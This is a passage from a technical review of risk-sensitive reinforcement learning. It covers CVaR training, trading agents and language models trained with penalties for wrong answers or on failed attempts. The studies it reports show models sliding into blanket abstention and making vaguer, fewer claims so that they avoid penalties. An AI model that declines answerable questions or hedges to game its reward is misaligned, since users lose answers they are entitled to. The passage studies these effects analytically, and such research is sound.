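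Neither change worked alone in the maze. When α was gradually lowered without the harder conditions, the agent saw attempts at the long path but learned the short one, because early training was not cautious enough. With only the harder conditions, it remained blind to success. Greenberg and colleagues say that starting from an ordinarily trained policy would not help either, since that policy prefers the short path.

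The other two experiments used more practical tasks. In a driving game with α = 0.01, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The car trained with standard CVaR stayed too far back and scored worse than the car trained the ordinary way, even on the worst 1% of attempts. CeSoR's car kept a moderate distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare collisions that the ordinary car had. Its losses in the worst 1% of attempts were 28% lower than those of the other methods.

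The third task was to decide how many computer servers to run when demand surges about once in 72 hours. The agent from ordinary training ran four servers and added more during a surge. The agent from standard CVaR training ran eight all the time, and CeSoR's agent ran five and added more when needed. Compared with ordinary training, CeSoR reduced losses in the worst 1% of attempts by 44% and raised average losses by only 7%. Judging from Greenberg and colleagues' figures, the eight-server policy reduced the worst losses by about a third but raised average losses by roughly 60%.

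The remedy requires some control over training conditions, which a simulator offers, but a robot in a real building cannot arrange for more guards. Greenberg and colleagues also show how scores vary across test attempts, but not how they vary across repeated training runs. This omission matters when a method can get stuck by chance.

### Later methods for CVaR

Luo and Delage review several methods for using the discarded data without controlling the environment. A 2024 method by Luo and others mixes an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, which helps mainly where the cautious and ordinary actions are usually the same. Kim and Min's 2024 method trains a predictor of whether an attempt will end in the worst share of outcomes and weights that attempt's rewards based on the prediction.

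Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces every return above a cap with the cap. In the ten-attempt example with a careful policy that always earns 2, a cap of 2 turns the active policy's returns into +2 eight times and −5 twice, an average of 0.6. The idle policy averages 0 and the careful policy averages 2, so the careful policy has the highest average, and every attempt contributes to learning. However, the cap should equal the α-quantile of the best policy's returns, which designers rarely know before finding that policy.

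Luo and Delage's method, from January 2026, uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all quantiles below α. They add a term to training that raises those quantiles directly. An algorithm can update its quantile estimates after every step of every attempt, including successful attempts. The weight of the added term can fall to zero during training, leaving plain CVaR as the final objective.

They compared the methods in three simulated tasks, with ten training runs each and only 20 attempts per update. In a maze similar to Greenberg and colleagues', with α = 0.1, standard CVaR training failed. Kim and Min's method made progress at first and then lost it. Return capping reached high returns but did not settle on the safe path in every run, while the new method quickly did so. In a landing task where touching down on the right added large random rewards or losses, only the new method came close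 to landing on the left every time. In a balancing task with a similar noisy region, standard CVaR training learned to avoid it, but slowly.

These results support the view that much apparent over-caution in CVaR training is a learning problem. They provide less evidence about trade-offs between caution and average reward, because the random rewards in the landing and balancing tasks averaged zero, so an agent lost no average reward by avoiding them. Luo and Delage also left out two common walking tasks because agents there could earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would mean. No one has yet proved that the quantile part of their method converges from an arbitrary start.

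### Risk-seeking training of language models

If attention to the worst attempts can hide successes, attention to the best ones might reveal them. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on mathematics problems. A pretrained language model strongly favours certain ways of solving a problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to reinforce those and neglect rarer ones. Their method, RS-GRPO, uses exponential utility with a positive β. The advantage of a response with reward *r* becomes

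$$A = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta r_1}, \dots, e^{\beta r_N})} - 1\right)$$

The table applies this formula to groups of 16 responses, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The β = 0 row is ordinary training without division by the standard deviation, and the β = −2 row shows what a downside-sensitive version would do.

| β | Hard question, 1 of 16 right: right answer | Hard question: each wrong answer | Easy question, 15 of 16 right: each right answer | Easy question: wrong answer |
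|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.43 | −0.03 | +0.14 | −2.14 |
| 0 | +0.94 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 2 | +2.14 | −0.14 | +0.03 | −0.43 |

With β = 2, a rare success on a hard question gets more than twice the weight it has in ordinary training, and a rare error on an easy question gets less than half. A negative β reverses this, concentrating learning on the few remaining errors in problems the model nearly always solves.

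When rewards are only 0 or 1, the best policy for any single question is the same for every β, because exponential utility always rises with the chance of a right answer. The choice of β still affects what the model learns soonest and most strongly. Even a negative β could not make abstention worthwhile in this setting, though it could slow progress on hard problems.

Jiang and colleagues trained five models and tested them on six sets of competition-style problems. They report pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is right. The averages for three of the models were as follows.

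| Model | pass@1, GRPO → RS-GRPO | pass@32, GRPO → RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4% → 21.3% | 37.5% → 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6% → 28.6% | 45.3% → 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7% → 30.3% | 48.1% → 53.1% |

Across models, pass@32 rose by about 4 percentage points on average, while pass@1 stayed level or rose by about 2. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers also tracked individual problems over 1,024 attempts each. About 8% of problems went from no right answers under GRPO to a success rate of up to 40% under RS-GRPO, while 3% did the reverse. Another 3% went from always right to mostly right, while 1% improved from mostly right to always right. With RS-GRPO, the model solved more of the hard problems but occasionally failed on simple ones, as expected from the table of advantages.

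When given several hundred attempts per problem, two of the five models trained with RS-GRPO did no better than before any reinforcement learning, so the training had not widened the range of problems they could solve even once. A larger β also slowed the rise in training reward, and Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 as a compromise. Most of the test sets have only 30 or 40 problems, so small differences on any one of them mean little.

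### Trading agents that lose points for losses

Trading is a natural use for downside-sensitive rewards because investors already measure losses separately from gains. A trading agent can also easily reduce its exposure by holding cash. If it keeps half its money in cash, its return, volatility and largest fall all shrink by roughly half, so the ratio of return to largest fall barely changes. Better predictions would raise that ratio. To find out whether a penalty improved the agent's predictions or only made it hold more cash, a researcher needs to train the same agent with and without the penalty and record how much it invests.

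Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) do not report such a comparison in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*. Their reward adds annual return, performance relative to a benchmark and return per unit of market risk, then subtracts downside deviation. On Nvidia shares, the agent reached a peak profit of 42% with a largest fall of 8%. Competing strategies from a trading platform reached at most 38%, with falls of up to 15%. On Costco shares, the agent's peak profit was 22%, against 20% for its competitors.

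Smaller holdings alone can't easily explain the higher profit and smaller fall on Nvidia. But the competitors used different methods, so the advantage could come from the learning algorithm, the input data or the choice of stock as easily as from the penalty. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents with different reward weights and say that more weight on downside risk made trading more conservative, which suggests reduced exposure, but they give no figures for those agents. On Broadcom shares, they report an annual return of 36.4% and a Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of 1.04. That implies volatility of about 35% a year, but there is no unpenalised agent for comparison.

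Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, penalise an agent for falling below its previous peak. The agent traded 30 large technology-heavy stocks using prices and a language model's ratings of news articles. If *D* is the fraction by which the portfolio has fallen from its peak, the reward each day is

0.0001 × (day's gain / starting value) − 0.1 × D²

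The main comparison, which covers 2019 to 2023, is between this agent and simple investment rules, rather than a copy of the agent without the penalty. Buying equal amounts of all 30 stocks and holding them did better than the agent on every measure.

| | Penalised agent | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 190.4% | 243.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 42.5% | 36.7% |
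| Average return on the worst 5% of days | −4.2% | −4.0% |

Assuming a risk-free rate of zero, the returns and Sharpe ratios imply volatility of about 27% a year for both portfolios. The agent therefore does not seem to have held much less stock, and it did not choose stocks or time its trades well enough to make up for that. It is unknown whether it would have done even worse without the penalty. The choice of learning algorithm alone made a visible difference, since another algorithm with the same inputs averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.06 over 7 training runs, against 0.92 over 21 runs for the penalised agent.

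The result is surprising given the reward formula. A day's gain of 1% of the starting value earns 0.000001 points, while a portfolio that is 10% below its peak loses 0.001 points a day, a thousand times as much. An agent that never bought any stock would lose no points, so the best policy under this reward would be close to holding cash. Either training stopped far from that policy or the program scaled the two terms differently from the published formula. After a fall, the penalty meant to protect gains can also encourage the agent to take risks. If the agent sells everything at 10% below its peak, it keeps losing 0.001 points every day, and only a recovery stops the deductions.

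## Language models trained with a penalty for wrong answers

A language model that answers questions can avoid a penalty for errors more easily than a robot or a trading agent, because it only has to write "I don't know". Several research groups have trained models with such a penalty, and the models made fewer errors and declined more questions. It is harder to tell whether they also became better at answering.

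### Why the usual reward favours guessing

Many language models learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average reward whenever the chance of being correct is above zero.

Under group-relative training, this reward gradually eliminates abstention, because no group of responses ever makes abstention more likely. A group without a right answer has no effect. If one response is a lucky guess, the algorithm makes that guess more likely and the other responses, including any abstentions, less likely.

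In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, using a reward that did not penalize wrong answers. Right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, abstentions fell from 6% to zero, and wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Any claim that a penalty improves answers should therefore rest on a comparison with training that lacks the penalty, as well as with the model before training.

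### The threshold for answering

The three-outcome reward (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error) leads to the familiar threshold of λ/(1+λ). An answer that is right with probability *p* is worth

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Declining is worth 0, so answering is better only when *p* exceeds the threshold.

| λ | Chance of being right above which answering pays | Value of an answer that is right 85% of the time |
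|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −0.65 |

A designer can get the same thresholds by fixing the error penalty at 1 and changing the reward *a* for declining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining when *p* exceeds (1 + *a*)/2, which corresponds to λ = (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*). Mohamadi and colleagues use this formula to convert the rewards for declining in Jha and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from −0.95 to 0.3, into values of λ between 0.03 and 1.86.

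The threshold is calculated for a fixed *p*. In the effort-and-exit model, *p* also depends on how carefully the system works, so a penalty might raise *p* as well as determine when the system declines.

### Reinforced Hesitation on mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of this training Reinforced Hesitation. For the MATH experiment, they trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B from the same starting point, each with a different λ, on 3,994 problems. They then tested the copies on 2,538 other problems, with 16 responses per problem. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

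| λ | Right | Declined | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Estimated accuracy of the λ = 0 model on the problems this model mostly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 95.5% |

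The lightest penalty gave the best ratio of errors removed to right answers lost. Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed about six errors for every right answer lost. Raising it from 5 to 10 lost between seven and eight right answers for every error removed, which is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. The researchers chose when to stop each training run by its score on the same test problems, so the results may be slightly inflated. Between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the official solution only in notation.

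Mohamadi and colleagues provide most of the data needed to tell whether the penalty improved the model's mathematics. For each penalised model, they collected the problems that it declined at least half of the time and checked how often the λ = 0 model answered them correctly. The λ = 10 model declined 878 problems this often, and the λ = 0 model was right on these 75.2% of the time. Since the λ = 0 model's accuracy over all problems was 88.48%, it must have been right about 95.5% of the time on the other 1,660.

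The λ = 10 model's conditional accuracy was 95.8%, almost the same. Nearly all of the rise from 88.6% therefore came from leaving out harder problems. The gap was slightly wider at lighter penalties, up to 1.3 percentage points, but format errors could explain much of it. These count as wrong, and they occurred in about 1.6% of the λ = 0 model's responses, compared with 0.2% or less for the penalised models. The estimates are approximate because a model sometimes answers a problem it usually declines.

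The abstentions were well targeted. On the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model mostly declined, the λ = 0 model was right only 33.6% of the time, below the 50% threshold.

A designer can also get selective answers from a model that states its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained with RLCR, which rewards correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. They discarded the RLCR model's answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold for the chosen λ. At λ = 1, the two methods performed almost equally well. At λ = 10, both had an error rate of under 3%, but the RLCR model correctly answered only 42.7% of the problems, compared with 62.9% for the model trained with the penalty.

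### Logic puzzles and the decision to stop thinking

The same researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model has to use their statements to work out which people are lying. With λ = 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With λ between 1 and 5, it declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues report that errors fell below 2%, although their detailed results for λ = 1 imply about 3%.

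In the λ = 10 run, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles by training step 80, but only about 10% of them by step 300, while still declining over 95% of the hard ones. It could recover because it had not stopped answering completely. Training used groups of eight responses. If the model declined with 97% probability in each response, independently of the others, about 22% of groups would still contain at least one answer. Whenever that answer was right, it scored above the group's average, and training made answering more likely.

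The collapse into abstention at λ = 20 was a failure of learning, because a much better policy was attainable. Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20 per error, and it earned 0.559 points per puzzle, compared with 0 for declining every puzzle.

The experiment gave the model a reason to think less. Responses could not exceed 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and before training, the model exceeded this limit on 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. The penalty for running out of space was 1.5 times the penalty for a wrong answer, so raising λ also raised the penalty for thinking too long. Average response length began above 3,000 tokens and fell during training, but the averages plotted for each penalty combine answered and declined puzzles.

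In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% mentioned time or length (for example, "This is taking too long"), and 23% mentioned difficulty. The prompt told the model to decline if it could not finish within 4,000 tokens, which may explain much of this wording. In one example, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model but gave up one step before the solution. The λ = 0 model solved that puzzle every time, while the λ = 10 model declined it in 71.9% of attempts.

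On another puzzle, though, the λ = 1 model did better in a way that selective abstention cannot explain, because abstaining does not produce additional right answers. It was right 42.2% of the time and wrong 9.4%, while the λ = 0 model was wrong 93.8% of the time and therefore right at most 6.2%. But the researchers picked the puzzle as an illustration, and two training runs can differ on any single puzzle by chance. The λ = 0 run also used slightly different training settings.

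### Medical questions

The third experiment used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Without a penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered practically every question and was right 50.1% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 5, it answered 7.25% of the questions and got 87.0% of those right. On a medical test it had not trained on, it answered 5.6% of the questions and got 85.7% of those right.

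With λ = 10 the model declined 99.6% of the MedMCQA questions. Unlike the collapse on the logic puzzles, this was close to the best policy available. At λ = 10, answering scores better than declining only when accuracy is above 90.9%, which none of the penalised models reached. With a 10-point penalty for each error, the λ = 5 model would have scored about −0.03 per question, slightly worse than declining every question.

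There is no sign that the penalty added medical knowledge. By the same estimate as for MATH, the unpenalised model would be right on about 62% of the questions that the λ = 1 model mostly answered, compared with the λ = 1 model's conditional accuracy of 59.3%.

### One model for every penalty, and asking again

Training a separate model for each penalty λ takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model that adapts to the penalty stated in the prompt. For each MATH problem, they drew λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The trained model declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher, but its rate of declining differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

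A model can do fairly well on this task without using the stated number. If it ignores λ, its average reward is the same as under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values. A model trained with λ fixed at 3.6 did slightly better than the adaptive one. The adaptive model seems to have learned this simpler policy first and then moved only slightly beyond it.

An abstention can also be used as a signal to ask again, because a language model's responses vary and it may answer a question it previously declined. On the logic puzzles, the researchers asked the λ = 1 model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and errors rose from 3% to 7%.

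This comes close to a forced-answer test, since almost no abstentions remain, and the penalised model (λ = 1) did better than the unpenalised one (λ = 0), which got 85% of the puzzles right in a single attempt and 88% with a majority vote over many attempts. The λ = 1 model may have learned to recognise when an attempt has gone wrong, so that it discards bad attempts as well as hard puzzles. The procedure then spends more computation on the puzzles that need it, without any single attempt having to be better.

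On MATH the gain was smaller, and the penalty mainly saved computation. The λ = 1 model got 90.3% right with up to 16 attempts per problem and an average of 1.43. The λ = 0 model got 88.5% right in one attempt and 91.05% by a majority vote of 16. Starting with the λ = 10 model and passing declined problems to models with successively lower penalties gave 89.97%, with an average of 1.58 attempts.

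### TruthRL and the value of an unpenalised comparison

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, using standard GRPO and the three-outcome reward with λ = 1. They tested the models with and without documents retrieved from a search. They also trained a version with two outcomes, in which abstentions and errors earned the same reward. The table gives the results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents.

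| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Two-outcome reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The penalised model gave more right answers than the model before training, although it abstained three times as often. This improvement came from the training in general, since the model whose training treated errors and abstentions alike gave even more right answers. The penalty itself turned about 20 points of errors and 4 points of right answers into abstentions.

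The same pattern held on average across four question sets, for two models, with and without documents. The drop in right answers was often larger than on CRAG. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong answers when trained with the two-outcome reward, and 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong when trained with the three-outcome reward.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining while keeping the error penalty at 1.

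| Reward for declining | Equivalent λ | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for declining because it gives the highest score when they subtract wrong answers from right ones. The middle row has an advantage because it was trained on that same score. If each error lost 3 points instead, the bottom row would score best. The experiment therefore shows that the reward for declining controls caution as the threshold predicts, but it doesn't establish which level of caution is right for a given use.

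### The early slide into abstention

Gao and colleagues tracked the first steps of training with the three-outcome reward at λ = 1. On Natural Questions, Llama's abstention rate rose quickly and its share of right answers fell. The fall occurred with all three batch sizes they tried (batch size is the number of questions per training step). With the smallest, 64, the model soon declined every question. The researchers call this the "abstention trap".

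To see how the slide starts, suppose that in a group of four responses to a question, the model answers correctly once, declines once and answers wrongly twice. The table shows the advantages under GRPO.

| λ | Right answer | "I don't know" | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 10 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 |

At λ = 1, the mean reward of the group is −0.25, so training reinforces declining, but much less than the right answer. At λ = 10, the two errors lower the mean to −4.75, and training reinforces declining almost as much as the right answer. Dr. GRPO, which Mohamadi and colleagues used, would make all the advantages larger at λ = 10 but keep them in the same proportion to one another.

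Wei and colleagues say that groups with at least one right answer discourage abstention. This group has one right answer, but its mean reward is negative, so abstention receives a positive advantage even at λ = 1.

Training favors abstention more strongly in groups without any right answer. In a group with three errors and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +1.73 regardless of the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that groups containing only errors and abstentions dominated the early training signal about when to abstain. At that stage, the model had not yet learned to answer questions it could have answered with more training.

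It probably also matters that "I don't know" is the same response to every question, while each right answer is different. Reinforcing an abstention on one question could easily make abstention more likely on others. The researchers did not test this explanation, but abstention did increase on unrelated tasks. After training on Natural Questions with the three-outcome reward, Llama declined 28.1% of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, up from 2.1% before training. Its share of right answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

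Once a model abstains in every response, it gets no further training signal, so it keeps abstaining even if it could answer many of the questions.

### Rewards that vary with difficulty

KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, bases the reward for declining on the other responses in the group. If at least one response is right, the model could evidently have answered, so declining earns −1, the same as an error. If no response is right, declining earns +1 and an error earns −1.

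This rule alone does not prevent the slide toward abstention, because groups without a right answer are common at the start. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the ordinary two-outcome reward, which gives abstention no advantage, and the other half use the new rule. In the second, all questions use the new rule. These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions.

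| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Two-outcome reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-outcome reward, λ = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL's rule without the mixed first stage | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

When the first stage used only the two-outcome reward, the model stopped declining to answer and never started again in the second stage. Training can only reinforce responses that the model still produces, so a model can get stuck always answering or always abstaining.

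Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL reduced errors while raising the share of right answers by 4 percentage points over the untrained model. Training with the two-outcome reward raised that share by 17.6 points, so KARL produced fewer errors but much less of that gain. Whether KARL beats the plain three-outcome reward depends on how harmful an error is. For Llama, KARL scores higher if each error loses less than 1.5 points, and the plain reward scores higher above that. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the plain reward already scores higher at 1 point, although that model declined 83% of the questions.

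Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the reward for abstaining more gradually. They estimate a question's difficulty from *q*, the share of attempts that are right, and propose a reward of 1 − 2*q* for declining to answer. This reward is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

Putting this value directly into the reward raises the reward for abstaining on a hard question. That raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of a right answer. In a test of this version, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%. TIAR avoids the problem by first calculating the advantages with the ordinary three-outcome reward and then adding 1 − 2*q* to the advantage of each abstention. The next table applies all these methods to the earlier group with one right answer, one abstention and two errors.

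| Method | Right answer | "I don't know" | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-outcome reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Three-outcome reward, λ = 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| KARL's rule | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 − 2*q* as the reward for declining | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 |
| TIAR | +1.51 | +0.63 | −0.90 |

When a group of four responses has one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention, KARL discourages abstention because the group contains a right answer, while TIAR encourages abstention more than the plain reward does because two of the three attempts failed.

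Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. Their main measure, the abstention F1 score, is high when a model declines most of the questions it should decline and few of the others. For Llama, TIAR scored higher than the plain three-outcome reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and average accuracy was practically unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). They also claim the best F1 score in five of six categories, but that count combines the wins of two models and includes ties. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

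Neither method makes a penalised model answer more questions correctly than two-outcome training does on Natural Questions or, in the limited comparison available, on similar tests. The differences between rewards were small on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the trained models rarely declined to answer. Llama solved 85.2% of the problems after two-outcome training, 85.5% after three-outcome training and 86.1% after KARL. Qwen2.5 solved 91.4%, 88.5% and 90.4% respectively.

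### What happened when models had to answer

Forced-answer accuracy is a more direct test of skill. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports it for models trained with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A second language model compares each response with documents from the web. The response earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the documents and 1 otherwise.

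"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and two errors, the right answer and the abstention both receive an advantage of +1. Under this reward alone, a model that is ever unsure could do no better than to decline every question. A KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the model close to its starting point. In a test with a weaker KL penalty, the model produced very short, uninformative responses.

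The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on ordinary chat requests that called for factual information. They then tested them on PopQA, which asks for facts about people, places and works, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are the results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, declining allowed | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
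| Conditional accuracy | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Forced-answer accuracy | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

Training made the model much better at declining questions it could not answer, but when it had to answer, it was right about as often as before. With the option to decline, it made far fewer errors, and its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered nearly doubled. It declined 55.2% of all PopQA questions and answered 18.0% correctly. Forcing it to answer every question raised the share of correct answers by only about 2.6 percentage points, so it would have got roughly one in twenty of the declined questions right.

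The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern. Its error rate on PopQA fell from 82.2% to 46.6%, while its forced-answer accuracy stayed at 16.4%. On GPQA, its error rate fell from 55.1% to 37.3%, and its forced-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 44.2% to 42.6%.

These results are limited evidence about lost knowledge because Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. The forced-answer tests were among them, so the results could show a rise in forced-answer accuracy but not a large fall. Unlike the three-outcome reward, this reward scored a correct answer no higher than an abstention, so the model had no incentive to look harder for an answer when it could decline. A reward that scores correct answers higher than abstentions might affect forced-answer accuracy differently.

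In long answers, the model reduced its risk of a penalty by making fewer claims. When it wrote short biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Another version was rewarded for the proportion of its claims that the documents supported. It learned to make vague or trivially true statements, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. Even a model that never declines to answer can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by making fewer claims that could be wrong.

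The study's largest rise in forced-answer accuracy came from a reward with no specific penalty for errors. Training with a reward for overall response quality, as rated by another language model, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA from 48.2% to 52.2%. The same training lowered Qwen3-8B's forced-answer accuracy on PopQA from 20.2% to 19.2% and Qwen3-4B's on GPQA from 44.2% to 43.5%, so even this gain may be due to chance.

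## Language models trained on their failed attempts

When a model must answer every question, it can avoid penalties for wrong answers only by getting more answers right. Raising the penalty is a poor test of whether punishing failure improves skill, because standard GRPO cancels out the penalty's size when every answer in a group is either right or wrong. Training one model only on its successes and another only on its failures is a more informative test.

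### Rewarding successes or penalising failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of right and wrong answers separately, with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on the right answers, making them more likely, while negative sample reinforcement trains only on the wrong answers, making them less likely. The researchers had to turn off the usual subtraction of the mean reward, because if every remaining reward is −1, subtracting the mean leaves zero.

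They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses per problem, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. For example, with 2 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. For a large *k*, pass@k indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

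The table gives accuracy (pass@1) and then pass@256, both in per cent. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older algorithm that uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
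| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Penalising failures alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 percentage points, slightly more than rewarding successes alone and nearly as much as GRPO. It also left pass@256 unchanged, whereas the model rewarded only for successes could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved at least once in 256 attempts. The pass@256 differences on the other two tests are less reliable because both tests are small. On AIME, for example, the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems.

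The weighted combination counts each wrong answer ten times as heavily as each right one. It did about as well as the best alternative with one attempt and kept most of the range with 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably over hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not with the combination.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it writes long reasoning before answering. The researchers trained and tested it with this mode off. After training on wrong answers alone, it scored 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% under GRPO. The original model already scored 94.5% with thinking on, so training seems to have made an existing skill available with thinking off. Training on right answers alone did not do this and lowered performance on MATH and AMC23.

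### What happens to a single word choice

A simplified example shows how a model can learn from failures alone. Suppose the model's next step in solving a problem is a wrong one with probability 0.6, or one of two right ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If a penalty halves the wrong step's weight, the weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The chance of a right step has risen from 40% to 57%, although training only penalised the wrong one.

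Suppose instead that training rewards the second step and doubles its weight. The probabilities become 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. The chance of a right step rises here too, but the third step becomes less likely, even though it is also right. If this happens often, the model settles on the solutions it happened to find early and abandons the others, which lowers pass@k for large *k*.

In theory, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones should have the same effect, because their probabilities add up to 1 and raising one lowers the other. With unlimited samples, a basic policy-gradient algorithm would make the same average update from either. The difference that Zhu and colleagues observed therefore probably comes from learning from only eight responses at a time. A sample may include the correct step with probability 0.3 but miss the one with probability 0.1. Rewarding the first then makes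 the second less likely, while penalising the wrong step makes both more likely.

The real update differs from simple halving in two ways. It gives more of the freed probability to alternatives that were already more likely, so the 0.3 step pulls further ahead of the 0.1 step. It also becomes very small when the model gives a word a probability close to 1. Zhu and colleagues see these small updates as an advantage, because wrong answers contain plenty of ordinary grammar that training should not damage. But small updates also preserve the model's very confident errors.

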